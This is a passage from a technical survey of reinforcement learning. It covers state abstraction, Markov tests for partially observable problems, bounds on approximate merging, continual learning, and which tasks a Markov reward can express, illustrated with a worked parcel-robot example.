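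out of a discounted total of 10 steps. An intact parcel therefore accounts for about 18% of the weight. The one-step method treats every step as paying 0.18 for ever, which gives a value of 1.82. Monte Carlo averages over what really follows, which is 1.82 from an intact parcel and nothing from a broken one, and gives 0.18 × 1.82 ≈ 0.33. The discrepancy is about 1.49. If the robot always drives slowly, the parcel never breaks, both methods give 10, and the discrepancy is zero.

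The theory allows for exceptions like the slow driver. Allen and colleagues prove that if any policy gives a non-zero discrepancy, then all policies do except a set of measure zero, so a policy picked at random will almost surely reveal the problem. For the parcel robot, any chance of driving fast is enough to reveal it. Allen and colleagues also prove that the discrepancy is zero for every policy when the observations are Markov.

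A discrepancy of zero does not prove that the observations are Markov. In a problem called Parity Check, the agent sees two colours in turn and must then go up if they belong to the same family and down otherwise. The agent needs memory to do this, but the colours are balanced so that every observation has an expected return of zero, and both methods give zero under every policy. Adding a random one-bit memory almost always breaks the balance and produces a discrepancy. The paper suggests that such cases are rare.

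A more important limit for a modeller with several tasks is that the measure depends on the reward. If the parcel robot's owner rewards it only for time at the bay, the discrepancy is zero, because the camera image is then enough. A low discrepancy is therefore evidence that a state is adequate for the reward tested, but not for other rewards.

The researchers then used the discrepancy for training. They gave a recurrent network two value estimates with different settings of λ and penalised the difference between them. The network learned by proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They tested it on Battleship, a version of Pac-Man with short-range sensors, and two sizes of RockSample, a task in which an agent must remember which rocks it has sampled. Over 30 runs per task, the network with the penalty learned faster and finished with better performance than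 the ordinary recurrent network in all four tasks. In the larger RockSample task, agents without the penalty learned to leave at once for a reward of 10 and never improved on this. The proofs concern values that have converged, but the penalty acts on rough estimates during learning, so the evidence for using it in large tasks comes from these experiments.

### Compressing observations that are already Markov

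Sometimes the observation contains enough information but is far too large, as with a sharp camera image. For this case, Allen and colleagues proved in 2021 that an abstraction stays Markov under two conditions, assuming that each detailed observation comes from only one hidden state. For every policy that treats merged states alike, the abstract states must be as good as the detailed states both for inferring which action was behind a transition and for telling real successor states from states drawn at random.

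The light switch shows why both conditions are necessary. Suppose a sharper camera shows the switch, but the abstraction merges the two hallway states. One can still work out every action, since only moving changes the room and only flipping the switch leaves the robot in the hallway. But from a lit bedroom, the robot can enter the hallway only with the light on. The detailed states rule out the other hallway state as a successor, but the abstract state doesn't. The abstraction therefore meets the condition on actions but not the one on successors, so it isn't Markov.

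The conditions involve quantities that are hard to compute exactly, so the researchers turned them into training objectives. One part of the network predicts the action from two consecutive abstract states, and another learns to tell real pairs of consecutive states from shuffled ones. Neither part needs a reward. On a 6 × 6 grid that the agent saw only through noisy images, they trained the abstraction on random movements and then froze it. Averaged over 300 runs, an agent using the abstraction learned to reach a goal as well as one given its true coordinates. The proof shows that the shuffled pairs are needed, but this experiment doesn't, because an abstraction trained only to predict actions did equally well.

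They also tested simulated robots from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of movement tasks. Adding the two training goals to a strong image-based method sped up learning on four tasks and slowed it on one, usually with the same final performance. These results support the training method, but a low training loss does not prove that the abstraction is Markov.

### Acting well without a Markov state

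If no small Markov state is available, the modeller can try to solve the POMDP itself. With two possible observations and two actions, there are only four rules that choose an action from the latest observation alone. A rule for ten decisions that may use everything seen so far, with the first decision coming before any observation, must name an action for each of 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 observation sequences. There are 2¹⁰²³ such rules, or about 10³⁰⁸. This count alone doesn't show that the problem is hard, because a clever algorithm need not check every rule. But the 2024 paper by Allen and colleagues cites a 1987 result by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis that POMDPs are computationally intractable in general, and also mentions work on tractable special classes. An individual POMDP can be trivial. For example, if the owner pays only for an intact parcel, the robot should always drive slowly.

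Hutter takes a different route and asks whether the state has to be Markov at all. He groups histories into a small number of states, even though the groups may not predict one another properly. He then builds an ordinary MDP on the groups by averaging the transition probabilities of the histories within each one, solves it, and uses the resulting policy in the original problem. This works if the histories in a group agree about the value of each action. Let Q*(h, a) be the best expected discounted reward that can follow history h and action a, with rewards between 0 and 1. If Q* differs by at most ε within every group, for every action, the policy loses at most

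2ε/(1 − γ)²

compared with the best possible policy. With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.001, the loss is at most 0.2, on a scale where the highest possible value is 10. If ε is 0, the policy is optimal.

In one of Hutter's examples, situations in the same group have equal values but different transition probabilities. Four situations, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11, are grouped by their last digit. The chance of staying in the group ending in 0 is one half from 00 and zero from 10, so the groups are far from Markov. But 00 gives a small immediate reward, while 10 gives none and always leads to the higher-valued group. Hutter chose the rewards so that these differences cancel exactly. With γ at 0.9, 00 and 10 both have a value of about 4.74, and 01 and 11 both have a value of about 5.26.

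Grouping histories that share the same best action can still produce a model in which a different action looks best. Suppose there are two situations and the agent cares only about its next reward. Action α gives a reward of 1/6 in situation 0 and 1 in situation 1, while action β gives 0 and 1/2, so α is better in both. However, α always leads to situation 0, while β leads to either with equal probability. If the modeller merges the situations and averages each action's reward over the situations that action leads to, α appears to give 1/6 and β appears to give 1/4. β therefore looks better in the merged model, although it is worse in both situations.

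If all histories in a group have the same best action, with exactly the same value, the merged model gives an optimal policy. Hutter left open how much reward the agent can lose when the values are only approximately equal.

His most striking result limits the number of groups for any process at all, however many observations it has and however long its memory. For a loss of at most ε′, the number of states need not exceed

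(3/(ε′(1 − γ)³))^|A|,

where |A| is the number of actions. With two actions, γ at 0.9 and an allowed loss of 1, this comes to nine million. Histories of two observations and two actions pass that number at the twelfth step and go on growing. But a third action raises the bound to 27 billion, so "small" is relative.

Hutter acknowledges the objection that the grouping depends on Q*, and anyone who knew Q* would already know what to do. He answers that a learner can search through many candidate groupings and favour those that represent Q* well, whether or not they are Markov. He also suggests that his results may explain why algorithms designed for MDPs often work outside them. In a thesis supervised by Hutter, Majeed extends the theory to abstractions that merge actions as well as states, and examines when Q-learning converges even though the states are not Markov. Majeed claims that agents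 with suitable abstractions can act optimally in a very wide range of domains. The claim depends heavily on which abstractions count as suitable, and that can change with the reward because Q* does.

### Tasks in which learning never ends

Bowling and Elelimy (2025), in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the usual framework is wrong for agents that should go on learning indefinitely. They object to four habits that support one another: modelling the world as an MDP, looking for a fixed optimal policy, judging agents by expected total reward, and testing them on tasks that restart. An agent that finds a fixed optimal policy has nothing left to learn. The real world also doesn't restart. Someone who has read the paper, for example, can never return to the state they were in before reading it. Switching to POMDPs would not resolve the objection, which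 is mainly to the assumptions that accompany MDPs, such as the assumption that an agent can always get back to where it was.

They propose modelling the environment as a function that takes the history and the next action and gives the probability of each possible next observation, with no Markov assumption. The agent may still group histories into states, but these aren't assumed to describe how the world works. To judge an agent, they ask at each step how much more reward it would have collected from then on if it had changed its policy in some systematic way, such as always following one particular rule. They average this difference, called regret, over all steps so far. If the average tends to zero for every change under consideration, the agent is "hindsight rational".

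Bowling and Elelimy answer several objections, including the objection that nobody can know what a different policy would have earned. They reply that an agent whose behaviour is random enough can estimate this from its own experience by giving more weight to the actions the other policy would have favoured. They concede that regret can't rank agents, since different agents end up in different situations, and that benchmarks may still need expected reward.

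Because the measure covers only the situations an agent has reached, an irreversible mistake on the way there adds little to its regret. If the parcel robot always drives fast, for example, the parcel lasts two steps on average. Once the parcel is broken, driving slowly would gain nothing, so every later step adds zero regret and the average tends to zero. The robot therefore counts as hindsight rational even though it destroyed its parcel. The loss does show up in the ordinary discounted value from the start, which is 1.82 for this robot and 10 for a slow driver.

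*Position* (2026), which argues that deployed systems should keep learning, takes up the critique. It argues that in deployment the dynamics rarely stay fixed and the agent can rarely reset or revisit states, and it too defines the state as the agent's compression of its history. A review, *Advancements and Challenges in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025), takes the opposite view, though not in reply to Bowling and Elelimy. It holds that an MDP already defines a continual learning problem because its dynamics and rewards can change over time. This definition is looser than the usual one, in which a single transition function applies at every step. A modeller can reconcile the two by adding the date to the state, which makes any change in the dynamics part of one fixed transition function. But dates never repeat, so this brings back the problem that the agent never visits a state twice.

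## Choosing a state abstraction for one reward, several, or all

A modeller who has a Markov state, or a summary of the history that is close enough to one, often has more states than the task needs and must decide which to merge. One possible rule is Hutter's condition, that each action has the same value in all merged histories. Stricter rules give stronger guarantees but merge fewer states, and all of these rules depend on the reward.

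### Five rules for merging states

Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, put five such rules in a common framework. Two of them use the values of all actions. One uses Q*, and the other uses Qπ(s, a), the expected discounted reward for taking action a in state s and then following policy π. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, summarise what each rule guarantees. "Planning" in the table means solving the merged MDP, in which each abstract state's rewards and transition probabilities are weighted averages of those of the states it contains.

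| Abstraction | What merged states must share | Does planning give an optimal policy? | Does Q-learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-irrelevant | The reward and the probability of moving to each abstract state, for every action | Yes | Yes |
| Qπ-irrelevant | The value of every action under every policy | Yes | Yes |
| Q*-irrelevant | The value of every action if the agent then acts optimally | Yes | Yes |
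| a*-irrelevant | An optimal action and its value | Yes | Yes, but its value estimates may never settle |
| Policy-irrelevant | An optimal action | Not always | Not always |

Each rule is more lenient than the one above it, although the second follows from the first only if "every policy" means every policy that treats merged states alike. Under the a* rule, Q-learning's estimates may never converge unless the agent's behaviour stays fixed, but the actions with the highest estimates are optimal whether or not they converge. The policy-irrelevant rule fails as in Hutter's example, where α was the best action in both situations but β still had the higher value in the merged model.

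Policy-irrelevance is easier to check than model-irrelevance. Jong and Stone, who proposed policy-irrelevance, pointed out that checking model-irrelevance requires the true model of the environment, and that whether you can merge two states depends on how you have grouped all the others. You can check whether two states share an optimal action with only a learned policy, regardless of how you have grouped the other states.

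Walsh and colleagues compare three of the rules on a small grid world. Each state has a horizontal position, a vertical position, a colour and a counter. Besides moving, the agent can raise the counter, which always costs 1, or raise the colour, which costs 1 plus the current colour number, but neither is ever worth doing. The Q*-irrelevant abstraction drops the counter, which affects no action's value, but keeps the colour, which affects the value of raising the colour. The a*-irrelevant abstraction drops both because it ignores the values of actions that aren't best. With ten colours and ten counter settings, each position has 100 states in the full problem, 10 under Q*-irrelevance and 1 under a*-irrelevance. Policy-irrelevance drops the vertical position as well, but planning with the horizontal position alone gives a suboptimal policy.

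Many papers call a model-irrelevant abstraction a bisimulation. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) defines bisimulation by the same two conditions, on rewards and on transitions, and traces it to 1960 work on when merging the states of a Markov chain leaves a Markov chain. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) also treats the terms as equivalent. *On the relation of bisimulation, model irrelevance, and corresponding regret bounds* instead claims that model-irrelevance implies bisimulation but not the other way round. It presumably uses a looser definition of bisimulation, because under the usual one the conditions are identical.

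### When the abstraction has to suit every reward

An abstraction that is model-irrelevant for every reward function on the states can't merge any two different states. Suppose it merged s and s′. The reward function that gives 1 in s and 0 everywhere else would give them different rewards, so the abstraction wouldn't be model-irrelevant for that function.

This proof uses only the condition on rewards, so it holds for any transitions. It also extends to most of the more lenient rules. Under the same reward function, an agent in s′ collects nothing until it reaches s, so the best value from s′ is at most γ times the best value from s. The a* rule merges two states only if they share an optimal action and its value, which would make their best values equal. So s and s′ violate this rule, and therefore also the stricter Q* and Qπ rules. Only policy-irrelevance can allow any merging when the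 reward could be any function.

Even a single reward function can prevent any states from being merged under exact model-irrelevance, if it gives every state a different reward. If each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, this happens with probability 1.

A few very simple reward functions can together prevent an abstraction from merging any states. Suppose we number 1,024 states in binary and define ten reward functions, one for each digit, that give 1 when that digit is 1 and 0 otherwise. Any two states differ in at least one digit, so at least one function gives them different rewards, and an abstraction that is model-irrelevant for all ten functions cannot merge them.

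One can also count how many reward functions an abstraction loses. A reward function on n states is a list of n numbers, so the reward functions form an n-dimensional space. An abstraction that merges the states into k cells can express only the reward functions that are constant within each cell. These take one number per cell, so they form a k-dimensional subspace. For example, a map that reduces a building's 1,000 floor tiles to ten rooms keeps 10 of the 1,000 dimensions. It can't express a reward for standing on one particular tile.

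This count doesn't measure how much the lost dimensions matter. If the tiles in a room differ only in ways that nobody cares about, losing 990 dimensions does no harm. In the parcel example, merging the four states by position loses only two of the four dimensions, but they are the important ones. Any reward function on the four states is the sum of a base amount that depends only on position and an extra amount, positive or negative, for having an intact parcel at that position. The robot alternates between dock and bay however it drives, so the base amounts add up to the same total under every policy. Only the extra amounts can make one way of driving better than another, and the abstraction can't express them.

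### Enough to act, but not enough to specify

Position alone is still enough for the robot to act optimally under every reward function on the four states. Once the parcel is broken, "slow" and "fast" have the same effect, so either is optimal. The robot therefore acts optimally if it always takes the action that would be best with the parcel intact.

Four policies choose a fixed action at each position. The table gives their values when γ is 0.9 and the robot starts at the dock with an intact parcel.

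| At the dock | At the bay | Owner pays 1 per step with an intact parcel | Owner pays 1 per step at the bay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Slow | 10 | 4.74 |
| Slow | Fast | 3.19 | 4.74 |
| Fast | Slow | 2.44 | 4.74 |
| Fast | Fast | 1.82 | 4.74 |

For the owner who pays for an intact parcel, always driving slowly is the best of the four, and nothing else the robot could do would beat it. But no reward function on "dock" and "bay" gives the robot a reason to drive slowly, because every such function produces a column of identical numbers, like the one on the right.

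An abstraction is sufficient to act if some policy on its abstract states is optimal in the original problem. It is sufficient to specify if some reward function on its abstract states ranks policies in the same order as the intended reward. In the parcel example, position is sufficient to act but not to specify a preference for intact parcels.

In terms of the five rules, merging by position is policy-irrelevant for every reward function on the four states. It has the usual weakness of that rule, which is that a good policy exists but planning on the merged states won't find it. Each position has some average reward, and both actions lead to the other position, so "slow" and "fast" tie. A robot that breaks ties by driving fast earns 1.82 instead of 10. The modeller could plan with all four states and then give the robot the result, or run each policy many times and compare the totals the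 owner pays. Walsh and colleagues similarly note that methods which search directly for a policy may still work with a policy-irrelevant abstraction.

Estimating the value of a given policy places its own requirements on the abstraction. *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) introduces separate irrelevance conditions for this purpose, because the earlier literature concentrated on learning a good policy. In the parcel example, the merged model gives all four policies the same value, which shows why separate conditions might be needed.

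The deleted objection depends on the failure to specify. If the objector had claimed only that no single abstraction lets an agent act well in every task, the parcel robot would be a counterexample, at least for rewards on its four states. But a proof about most reward functions on "dock" and "bay" leaves out every reward function under which the robot's driving matters, including those of owners the robot could serve well.

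The parcel robot is also an unusually easy case, because its position is enough to choose an action. Suppose the firm installs a machine that mends a broken parcel only if the robot drives fast. An owner who pays for intact parcels now wants the robot to drive slowly with an intact parcel and fast with a broken one, so position is no longer enough. The same happens without the machine if the reward can also depend on the action and the owner adds a small bonus for driving fast once the parcel is broken.

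The bound in *The Myhill-Nerode Theorem for Bounded Interaction* (2026) also depends on whether the reward matches what the agent observes. The paper studies abstractions that merge whatever an agent of limited capacity can't distinguish. Over T steps, a policy's value in the merged model differs from its true value by at most L × T × ε, where ε bounds the error in the observations and L bounds how much the reward can change with such an error. If the reward depends on the observations, an exact merging preserves values. In the Tiger problem, L is 110 because the penalty for opening the wrong door depends on where the tiger is, which the observations don't determine. The paper calls the bound vacuous in this case.

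### Merging states that are almost alike

With realistic sensors, two situations are rarely identical, so exact rules may merge almost nothing even for one known reward. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, replaced "equal" by "within ε". For merging on Q*, with rewards between 0 and 1, they obtained the same limit on the loss that Hutter had proved for histories, 2ε/(1 − γ)². They also proved a bound for merging states whose rewards and transition probabilities are within ε:

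2ε × (1 + γ(|S| − 1)) / (1 − γ)³,

where |S| is the number of original states. The number of states appears because small errors in many transition probabilities can add up.

Abel and colleagues note that a bound is uninformative once it exceeds the highest possible value, 1/(1 − γ). The following figures come from evaluating the formulas at two discount factors.

| | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
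| Highest possible value | 10 | 100 |
| Largest loss, merging on Q* | 200ε | 20,000ε |
| This bound is useless from | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.005 |
| Largest loss, merging four states on rewards and transitions | 7,400ε | 7,940,000ε |
| This bound is useless from | ε ≈ 0.0014 | ε ≈ 0.000013 |

With 1,000 states and γ at 0.9, the second bound is about 1.8 million times ε. These bounds are worst cases, and Abel and colleagues report that approximate merging made the problem smaller with limited loss in a variety of simulated tasks. But a modeller who wants a guarantee for a task with a long horizon must keep ε very small. Merging on Q* has a tighter bound, but rewards and transitions are easier to compare before anyone has solved the task.

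A bisimulation metric gives a distance between states instead of a yes or no. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup introduced such metrics in 2004. In one common form, the distance between s and s′ is

d(s, s′) = maxₐ [ |R(s, a) − R(s′, a)| + γ W(s, s′, a) ],

where maxₐ means the largest result for any action a. W compares the next states that a can lead to from s and from s′. It is the smallest average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one set of chances into the other, measured with d itself. The best values of two states never differ by more than the distance between them.

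Suppose the parcel robot's owner pays 1 for each step the parcel is intact, and let d be the distance between an intact and a broken parcel at the same position. "Slow" preserves the difference between them, so d = 1 + 0.9d, which gives d = 10. This equals the difference in best value, since an intact parcel is worth 10 to this owner and a broken one nothing. If the owner pays only 0.01 per intact step, the distance is 0.1, and merging the two can't lose much value. If the owner pays for time at the bay instead, the distance is 0. Only the reward differs between these cases, so a modeller has to recompute the distances for each new reward.

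The bounds above assume that somebody knows the true model and computes the merged one from it. Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022) explain in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* why learning on the merged states is harder. A learner that receives only the abstract state is in a POMDP, because it can't tell which of the merged states it is in. The mix of states behind an abstract state also changes with the learner's behaviour, so its data are not independent samples from one fixed model. Ignoring this can lead to policies that are far from optimal, even if the merged states have similar rewards and transitions. Some methods have guarantees for this case. One extends R-Max, which explores by assuming the best about unfamiliar states, to abstractions that are approximate bisimulations, with a guarantee that holds for a finite amount of data. Starre and colleagues conclude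 from several studies that abstraction helps most when data are scarce, because a coarse model needs fewer samples but its errors remain even with more data.

### Abstractions for a collection of tasks

A modeller often has a collection of similar tasks rather than one known reward or a completely open one. The safest approach is to keep every feature that any of the tasks needs. Walsh and colleagues propose an algorithm that solves a sample of tasks, finds the features that matter in each, and keeps all of these for a new task. They state that if the sample is large, planning in the new task has the guarantees in the table of five rules, but they omit the proofs for space. If the sample is small or the new task is unusual, the algorithm may drop a feature that the task needs. For example, if the sample of owners contains only people who pay for time at the bay, the algorithm drops the parcel's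 condition, which may be all that the next owner cares about.

Work on lifelong reinforcement learning, in which an agent meets one task after another, treats the same problem more strictly. Abel describes the set-up in *State Abstractions for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, a blog post about a 2018 paper he wrote with three colleagues. The states, actions and discount factor stay the same across tasks. For each new task, a reward function and a transition function are drawn from a fixed distribution, and the agent interacts with the resulting MDP for some number of steps.

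Suppose three states have values of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and the modeller may merge states within 0.1 of each other. The middle state can join either of the others, but all three can't be merged. Finding the smallest number of groups under such a rule is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on all large cases. A transitive abstraction avoids this problem because its rule guarantees that if x can join y and y can join z, then x can join z. One such rule is to round every value down to a multiple of 0.1 and merge the states that match. Abel and his co-authors prove that transitive abstractions are quick to compute, that some of them preserve near-optimal behaviour, and that the best of them has at most 2^|A| times as many abstract states as the best non-transitive one, where |A| is the number of actions. This factor is 4 for two actions and 1,024 for ten.

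To cover many tasks, the paper defines PAC abstractions, named after "probably approximately correct" learning. The procedure samples tasks and checks which pairs of states would be safe to merge in each one. It then merges the pairs that were safe in at least a fraction 1 − δ of the sampled tasks. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, 185 tasks are enough to estimate that fraction for one pair to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. The main theorem shows that if a merging rule preserves near-optimal behaviour in a single MDP, its PAC version does so on average over the distribution of tasks.

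The average loss can be small even when some owners lose a lot. Suppose 95% of owners pay for time at the bay and the other 5% pay for an intact parcel. Merging intact and broken parcels is safe for 95% of owners, which is enough when δ is 0.1, so the procedure merges them. A robot that plans on the merged states may then drive fast for everybody. The remaining owners would lose 8.18 each, but the average loss would be only about 0.41. With δ at 0.01, the procedure would have kept the states separate.

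The amount of merging also depends heavily on how varied the rewards are. If each task gives every state an independent reward, uniform between 0 and 1, two states have rewards within 0.05 of each other in only about 10% of tasks. A PAC abstraction that merges only states with similar rewards would then merge nothing at any reasonable δ. The method is useful for tasks whose rewards have something in common.

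Abel also acknowledges that the procedure needs an unrealistic oracle, one that knows which pairs are safe to merge, and that it requires the distribution of tasks to stay fixed over time. The paper also proves that R-Max can lose its learning guarantee under abstraction, for much the same reason that Starre and colleagues give. The experiments used simple grid worlds, and Abel says they show only that these abstractions can help in some cases.

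Abel (2019), in *A Theory of State Abstraction for Reinforcement Learning*, says a useful abstraction should make planning and learning fast, preserve the quality of the solution, and be easy to construct. He credited the lifelong results with the second and third of these aims, and said that no theory yet achieved all three. His thesis, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), describes the PAC guarantee as making it likely that the abstraction can represent a high-value policy. This guarantee concerns sufficiency to act. It doesn't give the agent a way to find the policy, or establish which new rewards can be written on the abstract states.

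Another approach is to choose which predictions the model must get right, rather than require every transition to be accurate. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review, mentions value equivalence, an idea from Grimm and colleagues, as a possible basis for abstraction. The modeller chooses a set of policies and a set of functions that give each state a value. A model is value equivalent to the environment if, for every chosen policy and function, it gives the same expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. For the parcel robot, a model that ignores breakage is good enough if the robot is rewarded only for time at the bay and every function in the set depends only on position. That model is no longer good enough if the set also includes a function that gives intact parcels a higher value than broken ones.

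The functions play the same role here as rewards did in the count of dimensions. A model that gives the right expected values for two functions also gives the right expected value for every weighted sum of them, because expectation is linear. If the functions span all n dimensions and every policy is allowed, the model has to reproduce every transition probability. The modeller therefore saves effort only by ruling out in advance some of the values that states might have.

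### One large MDP and many small ones

Konidaris models a generally intelligent agent as a single large MDP, the ego-MDP. Its states and actions are those of the agent's own sensors and motors, and its reward function changes with the current task. For each task, the agent builds a smaller MDP with its own abstract states and actions, so no single abstraction has to suit every task. Konidaris admits in a footnote that assuming the agent observes the full state is too strong, for humans as well as robots.

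His main example is chess. AlphaZero, a program that learned to play by competing against itself for about four hours, received the board as an 8 × 8 array of pieces and chose among the legal moves. Its programmers had already done the abstraction. A robot with a camera and jointed arms would have to do it for itself, recognising the same position on boards of different sizes and colours, from any angle and in any light. The 8 × 8 array would not help the robot juggle or schedule a flight.

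A separate abstraction for each task works well for someone who builds agents, because the owner can specify a reward on the detailed states and the agent can act on a few abstract ones. This approach doesn't help a theorist who wants to leave the reward open, because the agent can't decide what to ignore until it has a task. The theorist would have to work with the ego-MDP itself, which may be enormous.

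Konidaris also warns that an agent can easily define abstract states that it has no reliable way to move between. He therefore prefers to start from the agent's skills and build the states needed to plan with them. In one of his projects, a robot had a skill for opening a cupboard, and its abstract states recorded facts such as whether it was standing in front of the cupboard, whether its arms were stowed, and whether the cupboard was closed. He reports a proof that the representation is necessary and sufficient for calculating the probability that the robot can carry out a given sequence of skills. This ties the abstraction to the skills as well as to the reward, so a robot that learns a new skill may need new abstract states.

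Amir, Langdon and Tiomkin (2024), in *Learning telic-controllable state representations*, use the goal to define the states. They describe a goal as a preference between probability distributions over experiences, and put two distributions in the same "telic state" if the goal ranks them equally. In their example, an agent takes 30 random steps along a line and wants to finish in a good region, between 1 and 3, rather than a bad one, between −3 and −1. It can distinguish the probabilities of these two outcomes only if they differ by at least 0.1. This divides its policies into those more likely to reach the good region, those more likely to reach the bad one, and those for which the chances are about equal. When the researchers moved the centre of the good region from 2 to 2.5, the agent could no longer reach the best telic state with a sufficiently small change of policy. Their algorithm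 then added an intermediate telic state that the agent could reach.

The example shows a representation changing along with the goal, but only on a line and with a policy that has two adjustable numbers. Telic states group the results of whole policies rather than the situations an agent meets along the way, so they can't replace the states of an MDP. In the parcel example, if the owner cared about the parcel's condition, telic states would distinguish policies by that condition, but they wouldn't show how the robot's driving affects it.

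Senapati and Hanna (2026), in *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces*, tested whether a neural network can learn which inputs to ignore from reward alone. They multiplied each input variable by a learned weight between 0 and 1 that was the same in every state. They trained the weights with the ordinary reinforcement learning objective, with no extra objective such as predicting the next state. The tests used 12 movement tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with 40 irrelevant variables added to each. Half of these variables were random noise, and the other half depended on the agent's actions but affected neither the rewards nor the relevant variables.

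They compared their method with an ordinary network and with one that received only the relevant variables. With each of three standard learning algorithms, the ordinary network did worse on average than the one given only relevant variables, and the learned weights recovered much of the difference. Many such algorithms train one network to choose actions and another to estimate values. Training the weights with either network's signal worked, but training one shared set of weights with both signals led to rewards near zero.

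The result is good evidence that an agent can learn a useful abstraction for one task from that task's reward, provided the same variables are irrelevant throughout. The researchers added the irrelevant variables themselves, so these were more clearly separate from the relevant ones than they would be in a real warehouse. No weight reaches exactly zero, so the network reduces the influence of the irrelevant variables but doesn't strictly merge any states. The weights suit only the reward they were trained on, so an agent may have to relearn them when its reward changes.

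## Checking that a reward function can express the task

An abstraction can make a reward impossible to write by merging states that the owner wants to tell apart. There are also tasks that no Markov reward can express, even when the state is Markov, the agent observes all of it and the modeller has merged nothing.

In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which seems to contradict this. It holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number the agent receives. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) connects the hypothesis with John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If both are right, solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build artificial intelligence.

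Whether the hypothesis holds depends on what counts as a task. If a task is a single deterministic policy that depends only on the current state, the hypothesis is true. As Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), the reward can be 1 for each action the policy would take and −1 for any other. But whoever writes this reward already knows what the agent should do in every state, so the agent has little left to work out.

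Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prefer to define a task as a ranking of all policies, for a practical reason. In robotics, for example, training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to rank the imperfect policies that training might produce.

### One speed for the whole trip

Suppose the robot carries an unbreakable crate. The robot's position is then the whole environment state, and the camera shows it. The owner is measuring wear on the motor and wants the robot to travel at the same speed on both legs of the trip, but doesn't mind whether that speed is slow or fast.

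If the robot starts at the dock and γ is 0.9, it makes 5.26 discounted visits to the dock and 4.74 to the bay, however it drives. Let x(slow) be 5.26 times the reward for leaving the dock slowly, let y(slow) be 4.74 times the reward for leaving the bay slowly, and define x(fast) and y(fast) in the same way. A policy that uses speed i at the dock and speed j at the bay has the value V(i, j) = x(i) + y(j), so

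V(slow, slow) + V(fast, fast) = V(slow, fast) + V(fast, slow).

Each side contains the same four numbers, so the two sides are equal. If both constant-speed policies were better than both mixed ones, the left side would be larger, so no Markov reward can express the owner's wish. Changing γ doesn't help, because it only changes the values 5.26 and 4.74.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, use the mirror image of this example, in which the agent must take different actions in the two states. They also mention a grid world where the agent should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. They consider three ways to state a task:

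- a set of acceptable policies, which should all be better than the rest;
- a partial ordering of policies, which might sort them into great, good and bad;
- a partial ordering of trajectories, meaning runs of some fixed number of steps.

Naming a goal leaves out too much of the task. In a small grid with a goal and a fire, for example, "reach the goal as quickly as possible" doesn't specify that standing still is better than walking into the fire.

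Abel and colleagues prove that for each kind of task there are cases that no Markov reward can express. The robot owner's task is an example of all three kinds. The constant-speed policies form a set, and ranking them above the mixed ones gives an ordering of policies. When two-step runs are ranked instead, the total reward is again one number for the dock plus another for the bay, so the same equation applies. They also show that some tasks cannot be expressed even if the designer can choose either the transition function or the discount factor as well as the reward.

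A reward function also cannot express a task that requires one policy to be better than another if the two differ only in a state the agent never reaches. Both policies have the same value from the starting state, whatever the reward. This hardly seems a defect, since the agent behaves identically under both.

Whether a reward function can express the task also depends on how strictly "acceptable" is defined. Suppose the owner accepts every policy except driving fast on both legs. If the three acceptable policies must all be exactly optimal, the equation makes the fourth optimal as well. If they only need to be worth more than the fourth, a reward of 1 for each slow leg is enough. The acceptable policies are then worth 10, 5.26 and 4.74, and the unacceptable one is worth 0.

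### A test that finds the reward or rules it out

If an environment is finite and its transitions are known, a modeller can test whether any Markov reward function can express the task. The modeller first calculates the discounted visits for each policy. A policy's value is the dot product of these visits and the unknown rewards, so requiring one policy to beat another gives a linear inequality in the rewards. Linear programming then either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist.

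Comparing every pair of policies would take too long, since 20 states and 4 actions already give about 1.1 trillion deterministic policies. Abel and colleagues compare the acceptable policies only with those that differ from one of them in a single state. Each policy in this example has 60 such neighbours. It is easiest to see why the neighbours are enough when every policy visits every state. If an unacceptable policy were optimal alongside an acceptable one, the modeller could change the acceptable policy into it one state at a time. Every policy along the way would be optimal, and the first unacceptable one would be a neighbour of an acceptable policy.

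For the robot with the crate, the program requires the two constant-speed policies to have equal values and maximizes the margin ε by which that value exceeds the values of the two mixed policies. The equation for the four values implies that ε cannot be positive, so the program reports that no reward function can express the task.

The test takes polynomial time if the rewards can be any numbers, but the problem is NP-hard if the designer must pick them from a finite list of values. The designer also needs to know the environment. The test extends to a finite collection of environments with the same states and actions, but a task may be expressible in each of them without any one reward function that works in all.

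Abel and colleagues then estimated how often no reward function can express a task. They used small random environments, usually with four states and three actions, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. Nearly every setting had some sets that no reward could express. The fraction that a reward could express fell as the acceptable policies became less alike, and it was higher when these policies only had to beat the others than when they all had to be optimal. Failures therefore also occur outside specially built examples. But the experiment doesn't measure how often people's actual goals are inexpressible, since people don't pick acceptable policies at random.

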